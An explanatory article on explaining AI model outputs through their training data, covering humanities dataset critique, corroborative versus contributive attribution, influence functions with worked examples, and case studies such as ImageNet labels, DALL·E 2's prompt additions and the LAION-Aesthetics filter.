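# Training-set criticism: what inspecting the data behind a model's outputs can and cannot show

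## What it means to explain an output by its training data

Training-set criticism means explaining or judging what an AI model produces by examining its training data. For example, a critic might search the data to find out why an image generator draws nearly every chief executive as a white man, or why a chatbot keeps giving the wrong date for an event. The premise is sound, since these systems learn most of their abilities from examples. But explaining one particular output this way is much harder, and people who say they have done it may mean quite different things.

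### How a model learns from examples

A model can be treated as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The training set is the collection of examples used to set their values. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* gives the example of a program that tells apples from oranges. A developer collects thousands of labelled photographs, and the program extracts a statistical difference between the two groups. A language model is trained on a large collection of text, usually called a corpus. It needs no labels because its task is to predict the next word from the words before it, and the correct word is already in the text.

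Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, use the words "Call me Ishmael" to explain what is new about today's language models. Older models counted how often "me" followed "call" in a body of text and turned the counts into probabilities. A neural network instead approximates the probabilities through its parameters, so it can handle sentences that nobody has written before. But because it keeps no counts, it has no entry to look up when someone wants to know where an answer came from.

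The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. In next-word prediction, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and amount by which the example pushes each parameter. Training computes the gradients for a few examples, shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. For a large language model, this process covers billions or trillions of words. By the end, a page about bridges and a page about baking have changed the same parameters.

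Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining comes first, uses most of the data and gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using smaller datasets such as sample answers or people's ratings of the model's replies. A puzzling output can come from either stage, so an explanation that appeals to "the training data" should specify which data.

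### Dataset critique and data attribution

Scholars in the humanities mostly call the practice dataset critique. Offert and Phan (2024), in *A sign that spells*, describe it as the default mode of academic critique of machine learning. *Excavating AI*, by Crawford, a scholar of AI, and Paglen, an artist, did much to set its direction. They spent two years going through hundreds of image collections, in what they call an "archeology of datasets". Their main example is ImageNet, a set of more than 14 million labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers relied on for a decade. It has 2,833 subcategories for people, and one picture of a child in sunglasses carries the label "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". Critics in this tradition ask whom a dataset represents, whom it leaves out and who profits from it. Crawford sets out these questions at length in *9 Ways To See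 A Dataset*. Much of this criticism needs no model output, because a label like the one on the child is bad even if no model ever learns from it.

Offert and Phan think that the habit of explaining outputs by training data has drawn attention away from other places where things go wrong. The case behind their title is a good example. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique that made its image generator, DALL·E 2, produce a more diverse range of people. A user, Andy Baio, then typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman" and "black" on them. Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to some users' prompts. Inspecting the training images would not have revealed this. In *The Market in the Model*, Salvaggio (2026) wants to keep dataset critique and extend it to the components through which an image model filters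 and compresses its data.

Engineers use the term "training data attribution" for something narrower. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) defines an attribution method as one that takes one output and the whole training set, and scores each example by how much it contributed to that output. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a single observation shifts an estimate. Koh and Liang revived it for deep learning in 2017 with influence functions, which estimate an example's effect without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) was an early attempt to do this for large language models.

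Engineers trace outputs to training data mostly for practical reasons, such as finding mislabelled examples or choosing better data, but the standard for an explanation is demanding. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) treats an attribution as a prediction that a model trained without the examples in question will no longer show the behaviour. This definition is exact, but the paper adds that retraining a large model to check the prediction costs too much, so engineers usually cannot confirm attributions directly for the biggest models.

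Some studies combine the two traditions. Roland and So asked a literary critic's question, what novels do to a language model, and answered it by training two versions of BERT, an early Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They trained one on two billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on one and a half billion words of Wikipedia and half a billion words of fiction. On Wikipedia articles outside both training sets, the version trained with fiction predicted 63% of hidden words correctly, against 65% for the other, but it did better on words such as "you", "her" and "could". On unseen novels it scored 66% against 54%. When the models generated sentences, the version trained with fiction produced dialogue and inner thoughts, and the other produced election dates and chart positions.

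That is evidence that a body of fiction changed the outputs. But it covers half a billion words at once, so it does not show what effect each novel had. Both versions were trained on the same total number of words, so the comparison is between the novels and the Wikipedia text they replaced.

### One wrong year and three questions about it

In an invented example, someone asks a language model when the Ostrey Bridge opened, and it answers 1931 instead of the correct year, 1934. A person who suspects that the training data caused the error can ask three questions, which are easy to confuse.

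Anyone with access to the corpus can search it for the wrong year, 1931. They will almost certainly find it, but the result is useless because "1931" appears in a huge number of documents. Even a page that contains both "Ostrey Bridge" and "1931" may only be giving the year construction began. Finding no such page would be more informative, although the search could miss a page that uses another name for the bridge or writes the year out in words.

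Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the pages that state that the bridge opened in 1931 a corroborative attribution. A page can corroborate an output by containing the same words, by paraphrasing it, or by making a statement from which it follows. Suppose a search finds a tourist board's page with the sentence "The Ostrey Bridge opened to traffic in 1931", and four copies of it on other sites. These pages appear to have caused the output.

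Worledge and colleagues point out that a corroborating source need not be in the training data; it could be an old newspaper in a library. They also point out that which pages corroborate an answer does not depend on the model. If another model trained on a different corpus gave the same answer, the same pages would corroborate it. Corroboration alone therefore cannot explain why this particular model gave that answer.

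Would the model still answer 1931 if those pages had been missing from its training set? That is a question of contributive attribution, and it is about cause. Write z for the pages, and f for some number that one can measure on the model, here the probability it gives to the answer "1931". The effect of removing z is

f(parameters learned without z) − f(parameters learned with z).

Suppose the probability of the wrong answer is 0.60 with the pages in the training data and 0.10 without them. Removing the pages lowers the probability by 0.50, so they account for most of it. If the probability without them is still 0.58, removing them lowers it by only 0.02, and the pages don't explain the answer, however well they match it. The error may have come instead from pages that give the construction date, or from the large amount of text about other bridges of the early 1930s.

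Two training runs on the same data do not end with exactly the same parameters, so a gap of 0.02 between two single runs could be noise. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the difference over the randomness of training. The difference also depends on which documents z includes. If only the tourist board's own page is removed, the model still learns the error from the four copies, so the difference may be close to zero when any one page is removed and large when all five are. Matlin and colleagues note that, in general, adding up the scores of single documents does not give the effect of the group.

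Engineers usually take f to be the loss, but Worledge and colleagues object that the loss can change while the meaning stays the same. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. Under their proposal, a source would count as having contributed to the content of that answer if removing it changed the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if the new answer were 3,475,000 metres.

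In real models too, the passages that corroborate an output can differ from those that contribute to it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared the passages that a keyword search and a gradient-based method retrieved for several thousand factual questions, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while the gradient-based method was better at finding passages that influenced the model, measured by how much one further training step on them raised the probability of the answer. (This measure is a proxy for the formula above, since it adds a training step rather than removing data.) Many of the influential passages did not state the fact and seemed instead to reinforce something general, such as which names are common. The mismatch shrank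 as the models grew and learned from more text.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

Matlin and colleagues draw finer distinctions in a November 2026 position paper, which has no experiments of its own. The paper is about how developers should choose text for pretraining, but the distinctions are just as useful for judging an explanation of an output.

| Question | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves unproved |
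|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores, for a stated output or behaviour and a stated change to the data | That the same data will be useful in a later training decision |
| What might explain the contribution? | A reading of the data's content, wording and structure, with rival explanations in view | That the model really depends on the pattern the reader found |
| Does the relationship predict unseen outcomes? | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in making them | That changing the training data would have the predicted effect |
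| Does a change to the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and covers its side effects | That the reason for the change was right, or that it would work elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately validated account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | That this account points to the best data for the future |

Suppose an attribution method gives the tourist-board pages the highest scores in the bridge case. Those scores estimate how much each page contributed to the output, and another method might rank the pages differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want after others have failed to support it. Anyone judging such a claim should ask which other methods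 its author tried.

A description of the training data that makes sense to a human reader is still only a hypothesis about the model. The investigator reads the five top-scoring pages, finds the same wrong sentence in each, and decides that repetition is the explanation. But the pages also share a source and a turn of phrase, and either might account for the scores equally well.

If the tourist board's text caused the error, the model should also repeat the wrong dates that the board gives for other bridges. Even if it does, the board may have taken all its dates from an old guidebook that is also in the corpus, in which case deleting the board's pages would change little. To test this, the investigator deletes the pages and retrains the model, and its answer changes to 1934. This is good evidence that the pages mattered if the change holds across repeated runs and does not occur when the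 same amount of unrelated text is removed instead. It does not show that repetition was the reason, since a single copy might have been enough. Finding out how the pages altered the computation that produces the date would require studying the inside of the model.

These questions don't have to be answered in order. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that a change to the data can work before anyone understands why, and their example is Coalson and colleagues' (2025) attempt to make a small language model less toxic. Coalson's team scored training documents by their influence on toxic outputs. Removing the top-scoring 10% cut toxicity by at most a tenth. Removing half cut it by a third but clearly damaged the model's general command of language.

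The document scores had mixed real abuse with stray words in harmless text and with function words that any two texts share. The team then scored single tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and penalised about 2% of them during pretraining. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. It is not yet known whether the same selection would work on a different corpus, because the tests on larger models reused the same slice of web text.

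## How to examine a small dataset and compare it with a model's outputs

Reading a fair part of a training set can rule out many explanations for a model's outputs without any retraining. It is best to examine the outputs first, because a large enough dataset contains something that seems to explain any pattern, including one the outputs don't show.

### Describing the outputs

An image generator starts each picture from random noise, so one odd picture may be due to chance. *How to Read an AI Image*, Salvaggio's essay for Cybernetic Forests, describes a method in which the critic picks one interesting picture and generates more from the same prompt. Nine fit in a grid that is easy to compare. Salvaggio suggests going up to 18 or 27, and has sometimes made as many as 120. The news site Rest of World made 3,000 per prompt when it used the method to study stereotypes. The critic notes what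 recurs and what never appears, then asks what the training data would have to contain or lack to produce those patterns.

In the first round, Salvaggio deliberately picks pictures that stand out. This helps to form a hypothesis but cannot test it. To test it, the critic goes through pictures without choosing among them and counts how many fit the hypothesis and how many don't.

Salvaggio noticed that a face generator distorted Black women's faces more than others, and guessed that its training set, FFHQ, contained few images of Black women. Black women appeared in less than 3% of the images, and white women in nearly a quarter. Salvaggio made the guess before opening the data, which counts in its favour, but nobody retrained the generator on a more balanced set to see whether the distortion went away.

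In a second case, DALL·E 2 was asked for photographs of humans kissing and drew only couples of a man and a woman, whose lips never quite met. OpenAI had not released the training data, so Salvaggio searched LAION, a collection of captioned web images used to train the rival generator Stable Diffusion. Almost all the results for "kissing" showed women kissing women, which did not fit the obvious guess that the training data had few same-sex couples. DALL·E 2 also rejected a request for two women kissing as explicit, although it would draw two men kissing. Salvaggio suspects that OpenAI's filter for explicit material had removed the women from the training data. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect, since LAION is another model's data and a block on prompts does not show what a filter removed before training.

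There is better evidence that OpenAI's filters skewed the data in general. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the original data. Comparing the trained models helps show whether filtering caused the difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI then gave the under-represented images more weight in training, which brought both changes down to about 1%.

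### Where the data came from and who labelled it

A critic who has the data should find out where it came from, how its makers chose what to keep, and who labelled it. The labels are often the quickest part to read. Crawford calculates that looking at every picture in ImageNet for ten seconds would take four and a half years, whereas its categories of people fit in a spreadsheet. Crawford and Paglen began studying training sets in 2017 by working through spreadsheets and thousands of images by hand. For ImageNet they also had automated tools built by the researcher Leif Rygge. They then trained a model, ImageNet Roulette, to show the public how the categories sort people. A classifier like this can only output labels from its training set, which makes the link between data and output unusually direct.

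Labels can also explain outputs that look like mistakes. ImageNet's makers collected pictures for each category from search engines and paid people to confirm that the object was there. Each picture got only one label, so a model that answers "wing" for a photograph of a plane labelled "airliner" is marked wrong. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, took each answer marked wrong when a standard classifier was tested on ImageNet's validation pictures, and asked five people whether it was relevant to the picture. At least four of the five approved more than half of these answers, and counting those as correct lowered the error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%.

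### Counting what appears together

The next step is to count how often each category occurs and what occurs alongside it. Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Not a statistical accident*, argue that the second count matters most. A dataset contains no definition of "woman", so whatever usually appears in pictures of women serves as one. Their example is Visual Genome, a set of 108,077 images whose makers wanted to teach computers about "our visual world". Each image comes with a list of its objects and the relations between them, such as "man behind woman".

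In Visual Genome, the labels "man" and "woman" appear on 13,533 and 5,621 images, but some people carry only a label such as "worker" or "player", which made them harder to find. The team ran a person detector, which added 8,859 images to those found by label. About 4% of the additions were false alarms, mostly billboards, dolls and statues. A program then sorted the image descriptions into 15 topics. Five of these were sports, which suggested that the dataset shows people mainly at leisure.

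To check, the researchers labelled 1,000 images by hand as sport or not sport, trained a simple classifier on half of them and tested it on the other half. It was right 96.4% of the time. They did the same for work. The classifiers marked 31.2% of the images as sport and 16.9% as work. The figure for work is probably too high, because the researchers tuned that classifier to miss as little work as possible. In its test, 49 of the 74 images it marked as work did not show work, and only 36 of the 500 test images, about 7%, did. But the hand-labelled examples covered only a few jobs, such as cooks, bus drivers and office staff, so the classifier may have missed others. The researchers also left out athletes and performers.

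The imbalance is large enough to remain despite these problems. Fabbrizzi and colleagues also see an American point of view in the data, which has a lot of baseball, tennis and surfing. Over a thousand images include elephants or giraffes, and the rarer pictures from outside the West look like holiday photographs. But the researchers didn't examine any model's outputs, and they leave open whether a model trained on Visual Genome would learn the same view of human life.

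Raw counts can mislead when some categories are common everywhere. A standard correction is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word occurs in part of a dataset with how often it occurs in the whole:

PMI = log [ P(word in a caption, within the part) / P(word in a caption, overall) ]

If "woman" is in 2% of all captions and 3% of the captions in the part, the ratio is 1.5 and the PMI is positive. A PMI of zero means the word is as common in the part as in all captions.

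Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, used this measure on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a filter that predicts how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION, the non-profit that made the filter, used it to select about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on them. About 625,000 of these images score 6.5 or more, and researchers often use that subset to refine image generators.

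Captions that mention women were more likely than chance to be in the top subset, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Absolute counts are also useful because PMI doesn't show how common a word is. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) have the same PMI, −0.95, but "white" occurs in 9,617 of the top captions and "Latino" in 26. "Woman" occurs in 15,706, "gay" in 102 and "non-binary" in none. Taylor and colleagues note that people may not mention in a caption that someone is white, so word counts can't be read as counts of people.

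They also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Taylor and colleagues read this as a preference for Western and Japanese art, although they allow that the predictor may score flat pictures higher than objects. The second explanation is plausible, because Greek and Roman art, which is also Western, had the lowest median score of any department. A test on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt avoids most of this problem and shows a clear preference for realism. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso.

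To find out where these preferences came from, the researchers traced the predictor's training data. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site, along with ratings that members gave between 2002 and 2012. Another third were AI-generated pictures, and 50 volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for those. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, used his own taste to decide how to combine the sources. These raters plausibly preferred realistic photographs and paintings, but the researchers did not measure how much of this preference reaches Stable Diffusion's pictures, because they did not train a generator with and without the filter.

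### Finding the nearest training items

Counts describe a whole dataset, but sometimes a critic wants to know whether one generated picture copies a particular training picture. The usual check is to measure the distance from the output to every training picture and look at the closest ones. The simplest distance compares pixels:

d(x, y) = √ Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of pixel i in the two pictures.

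Searching for the training picture whose pixels are closest to an output's can miss copies. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), Theis, van den Oord and Bethge cropped 50,000 small photographs and then moved the cropping window by one to four pixels. In one example, a shift of two pixels, which a person would hardly notice, made a different training picture the nearest. A model that stored slightly shifted copies of its training data would therefore pass the test. *SolidMark* (2025) notes that a common version of the test also makes the opposite error, flagging pictures of a single plain colour as copies when they are not.

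The alternative to comparing pixels is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that another neural network assigns to pictures so that similar ones lie close together. This can change which training image counts as the nearest neighbour. For a generated chief executive, it might be any portrait with the same grey background when comparing pixels, but a different man in a similar suit when comparing embeddings. According to *SolidMark*, however, a widely used embedding called DINO is poor at detecting exact copies, and another, SSCD, is reliable only on datasets like the one its network was trained on.

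Each distance misses something, so careful studies combine several. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a search with 100,000 generated pictures. For each one, the search finds the 50 nearest training pictures by pixels and checks whether the nearest is much closer than the rest. This helps distinguish a copy, which should have one close neighbour, from a picture of something like blue sky, which has many. The search then compares the suspicious cases again using embeddings. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) reports a search by five distances at once, which found no near-duplicates. The agreement is reassuring, but the test covered only one generated picture for each of five source images, far too few to rule out occasional copying.

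One way to judge whether an output is suspiciously close to the training set is to compare that distance with its distance to similar pictures that the model never saw. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) describes a pitfall in this comparison. If 80% of the data went into training and 20% stayed out, the nearest training item will tend to be closer than the nearest held-out item simply because there are four times as many to choose from. One remedy is to compare the output with equally large samples from each set.

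A near-exact copy of a training picture is strong evidence that the model learned from that picture, and the critic should then count how many times it occurs in the data. OpenAI found that the pictures DALL·E 2 reproduced appeared many times in the dataset. If the output isn't a near-exact copy, its resemblance to the nearest training picture doesn't show that the picture influenced it, because some picture has to be the nearest even if it had no effect.

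### Typical items and the ones they miss

To get an overview of a dataset, a critic could look at its most typical items, but these hide its minorities. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed a method called MMD-critic that selects typical items ("prototypes") and then items that the prototypes represent badly ("criticisms"). It needs a similarity score k, which is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For a dataset of n items and a set S of m prototypes, the method looks for the S with the highest value of

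J(S) = (2/nm) Σ k(item, prototype) − (1/m²) Σ k(prototype, prototype)

The first sum, over every pairing of an item with a prototype, raises J when the prototypes resemble a lot of the data. The second, over all pairs of prototypes, lowers J when they resemble each other. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the method adds one prototype at a time, always the one that raises J most.

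Suppose a dataset has 90 photographs of executives at desks and 10 of executives on factory floors, and k is 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two desk photographs give J = 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, while one of each kind gives J = 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The method therefore selects two desk photographs and none of factory floors.

The criticisms are there to repair this. For any item x, the method computes

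f(x) = (average similarity of x to the whole dataset) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

For a factory photograph, f is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10, so the prototypes under-represent such pictures. For a desk photograph, it is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. The method selects items for which f is far from zero, with an extra term that favours variety among them. If it picks two criticisms here, it will pick one factory photograph and one more desk photograph, so a criticism can be a common kind of item.

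Kim and colleagues tested this on four people, all men. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new picture belonged to. The participants got 87.5% right with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen pictures and 56% with hundreds of unsorted ones. They were fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes a question, compared with 1.37 when criticisms were added. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title as the paper, notes how few participants there were and asks how much of the result is due to the embeddings.

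Stock and Cisse got less encouraging results in a larger test, which collected 1,600 answers to a similar task. People who saw MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms were right 50.64% of the time, compared with 53.18% for those who saw only its prototypes and 49.80% for those who saw random pictures. With a margin of about three points on each figure, MMD-critic did no better than random pictures. Stock and Cisse write that adding criticisms always helped, but in their own figures for MMD-critic, accuracy was lower with criticisms than without.

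The paper's own method did better, at 57.06%. It makes tiny changes to a picture to mislead the classifier and counts how many rounds of changes it takes to alter the classifier's answer. Pictures that still get the same answer after ten rounds become the prototypes, and those that get a different answer after one round become the criticisms. The selection therefore depends on what the model has learned as well as on the data.

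In the category "basketball", about 55% of the training pictures included a white person and 53% a Black person. But 44% of the prototypes included a white person and 78% a Black person, while among the criticisms it was 90% and 20%. Stock and Cisse then took pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The classifier labelled the photographs of Black people "basketball" and gave the others a different label.

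A critic who had counted only the basketball pictures would have found them balanced and stopped there. Stock and Cisse do not know the cause, but they suggest that Black people are rarer in ImageNet's other categories. If Black people appear in 53% of the basketball pictures and, say, 5% of the rest, skin colour helps the classifier to guess "basketball" even if the basketball category is balanced. The explanation would still be in the data, but finding it would require counting the other categories too.

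### When the data is the wrong place to look

DALL·E 2 is a case where even a complete count would have failed. Offert and Phan cite researchers at Hugging Face and Leipzig University, who found that it drew people who looked white and male 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "Director". A critic would naturally look for the reason in the training pictures of executives. (The study came out in 2023, so its figure may not describe the model as it was before OpenAI's change in July 2022.)

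OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for more diverse pictures on 18 July 2022. It said that the technique worked "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds when the technique was used. Offert and Phan argue that a user could only assume that OpenAI had improved its sampling or changed what the model had learned, but the phrase "at the system level" hinted at another explanation.

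Andy Baio's test prompt, "a sign that spells", worked because it was unfinished. If the system adds "black", the model receives "a sign that spells black" and draws the word on the sign. Baio also got signs with "Africa" and "female" on them. The added words explain why the pictures changed that summer. By December 2023, ChatGPT was rewriting prompts for the newer DALL·E 3 and showing users the result, so that "a lawyer" could become a "young East Asian male lawyer".

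An added word helps only with the prompts that trigger it. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports that DALL·E drew varied people when prompted with occupations, but that prompts mentioning Africa still produced images of poverty and "a happy couple" still produced a man and a woman. A critic who sampled only job titles would conclude that the problem had gone. It also makes sense to record the date of every sample, since a company can change its prompt additions overnight.

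The model itself can also be a source of bias. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued against the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Suppose 70% of the executives in a training set are men. A generator that draws from the data in proportion will produce 70% men, but one whose design favours the most typical result may produce 95% from the same pictures. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) found some signs of this in Stable Diffusion XL, whose outputs were more biased in certain respects than the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. This supports Hooker's argument if that dataset is representative of the XL version's training data.

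Hooker also doubts that correcting the data is enough. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises the argument that developers would have to know in advance which attributes cause harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. Even then, a model could learn the same distinction from something correlated with it, as clothing often is with gender. Visual Genome's labels are incomplete, since some people are labelled only as "player" or "worker". LAION's captions are also incomplete if they omit that someone is white.

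## How to estimate the effect of single examples in a small model

The most reliable way to test whether a training example affected an output is to retrain the model without that example and compare the outputs, which is called leave-one-out retraining. Testing every example in a training set of 50,000 this way takes 50,000 training runs, and more if the investigator repeats each one. Most attribution methods estimate the results of these runs from far fewer runs, often just one.

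### A model small enough to check by hand

Take a training set of four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a model with a single parameter, θ, which is its prediction for every number. The loss on a number z is half the squared error:

L(z, θ) = ½ (z − θ)²

Training sets θ to the value with the lowest average loss, which is the mean, 4. Leaving out the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so θ shifts by −2.

A critic usually cares more about an output than about a parameter. Researchers measure the effect on an example called the query, usually by the model's loss on it. For a query of 1, removing the 10 from the training set lowers the loss from 4.5 to 0.5. For a query of 3, the loss stays at 0.5 because the prediction goes from 1 too high to 1 too low.

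### Deriving the influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model, by treating removal as a change in the example's weight. Training normally minimises the average loss R(θ), in which each of the n examples has a weight of 1/n. If one example, z, gets a small extra weight ε, training instead minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε to −1/n removes z.

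At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters θ′ satisfy

∇R(θ′) + ε∇L(z, θ′) = 0

If ε is tiny, θ′ is close to the original θ, where the gradient of R was zero. A short move away from θ changes that gradient by the curvature times the distance, H(θ′ − θ), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. This gives

H(θ′ − θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, and so θ′ − θ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

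Multiplying by the query's gradient turns the shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on the query q. Per unit of extra weight, this is

influence of z on q = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The training gradient, ∇L(z), shows how strongly training on the example would change each parameter. It is large when the model fits the example badly, which is why outliers and mislabelled examples often score high. The query gradient, ∇L(q), shows which parameters affect the loss on the query, so an example that mainly changes other parameters gets a low score.

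The inverse Hessian converts an example's pull on the parameters into the distance they move. Koh and Liang compare it to the "resistance" of the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would raise the loss on many of them, even a strong pull in that direction has little effect. They tested how much this matters on a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the Hessian, the formula scored every training 7 as helpful for recognising a certain 7, and every 1 as harmful. With it, the formula scored many of the training 7s as harmful.

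The formula gives the effect of adding weight to z, so a negative score means that z lowers the loss on the query. Multiplying by −1/n gives the predicted effect of removing z, which has the opposite sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines the score in terms of removal, so a positive score there means that the example helps. Readers of a ranked list of examples therefore need to know which convention it uses. If the query is the model's own wrong answer, the examples that "help" are the ones that made that answer more likely.

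### How far off a first-order estimate can be

In the four-number model, the gradient for the 10 is θ − z = 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. The predicted effect of removing the 10 is therefore −6/4 = −1.5, when the true shift is −2. The query gradients are 3 for the query of 1 and 1 for the query of 3, which gives these predictions:

| Query | Loss with the 10 | True loss without it | Predicted loss without it |
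|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 |

The second prediction is impossible, since half a squared error can't be negative. The impossible value comes from replacing curves with straight lines, which is what "first-order" means, and the estimate does this twice.

The first straight line is for the parameter. If the 10 counts w times as much as each other number, the best parameter is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w). Lowering w from 1 to 0.9 moves it from 4 to 3.846, and the influence function predicts 3.85. At w = 0, the prediction is 2.5 but the true value is 2. The predicted change is too small because it uses the resistance of all four numbers, and removing the 10 leaves only three. Dividing the predicted change of −1.5 by ¾ corrects for this and gives the true change of −2.

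In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) describe a correction of this kind for logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, but they found that it made little difference when they adapted the formula to neural networks. That makes sense for large datasets, where each example contributes little of the resistance. With 1,000 numbers averaging 4, removing a 10 shifts the mean by −0.006006, and the uncorrected estimate is −0.006.

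The second straight line approximates the query's loss. At θ = 4, lowering θ reduces the loss on a query of 3. The loss reaches zero at θ = 3 and then rises again, but the straight line continues below zero. Correcting only the parameter shift would make both predictions worse (falls of 6 and 2 instead of 4.5 and 1.5) because the two errors partly cancel here.

The estimates are most reliable for small changes to the training data. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of larger ones, such as removing all the patients of one hospital.

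### What the scores can reveal

The ranking can still be very informative. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on data from about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. They deliberately removed 20 children who were not readmitted, leaving the three who were and one who was not. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

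The fault was not obvious from the model's parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. The researchers then picked one misclassified child and calculated the influence of every training patient. The four children in the training set had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient. The three who had been readmitted pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed it away. The researchers had planted this fault in a very small group, so real faults may be harder to find.

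Influential training examples need not look like the query. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both recognised the same picture of a fish. In the simpler one, training pictures had less influence the more their pixels differed from the fish picture's, so a nearest-neighbour search would have found much the same pictures. The other classifier was a neural network, and some of the training pictures that most helped it recognise the fish were of dogs.

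### Why researchers add damping

The derivation assumes that the average loss has one lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the loss is almost flat in some directions, and developers stop training early.

Flat directions are a problem because the inverse Hessian divides by the curvature. Where the curvature is 1, a pull of 1 moves the parameters by 1. Where it is 0.001, the same pull moves them by 1,000, and where it is zero, the result is undefined. Damping adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction, which replaces H with H + λI. With λ = 0.01, the moves of 1 and 1,000 become 0.99 and about 91. Koh and Liang used this value for a small network that they had not finished training.

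*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. Damping therefore changes the answer as well as stabilising it. In the four-number model, which needs no damping, damping of λ = 0.5 would shrink the predicted shift from −1.5 to −1.0. If λ is very large, differences in curvature hardly matter and the method amounts to comparing gradients.

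A small λ can't make strongly negative curvature positive. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related measure of curvature that is never negative. They explain that the result estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit z slightly better or worse, with penalties for changing its parameters or its outputs on the training data. It no longer estimates the effect of leave-one-out retraining. An example that mattered a lot early in training could have very little effect on this adjustment.

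### Inverting the Hessian with EK-FAC

For a model with p parameters and n training examples, calculating and inverting the Hessian takes about np² + p³ operations, which is far too many for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang calculate H⁻¹∇L(q) once for each query, without writing out the Hessian H, and then multiply the result by each training gradient.

To find H⁻¹v for a list of numbers v, researchers can start with r = v and repeatedly replace r with v + (I − H)r. If H is 0.5 and v is 1, r takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the answer, 2. In a large network this can take thousands of rounds, and each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

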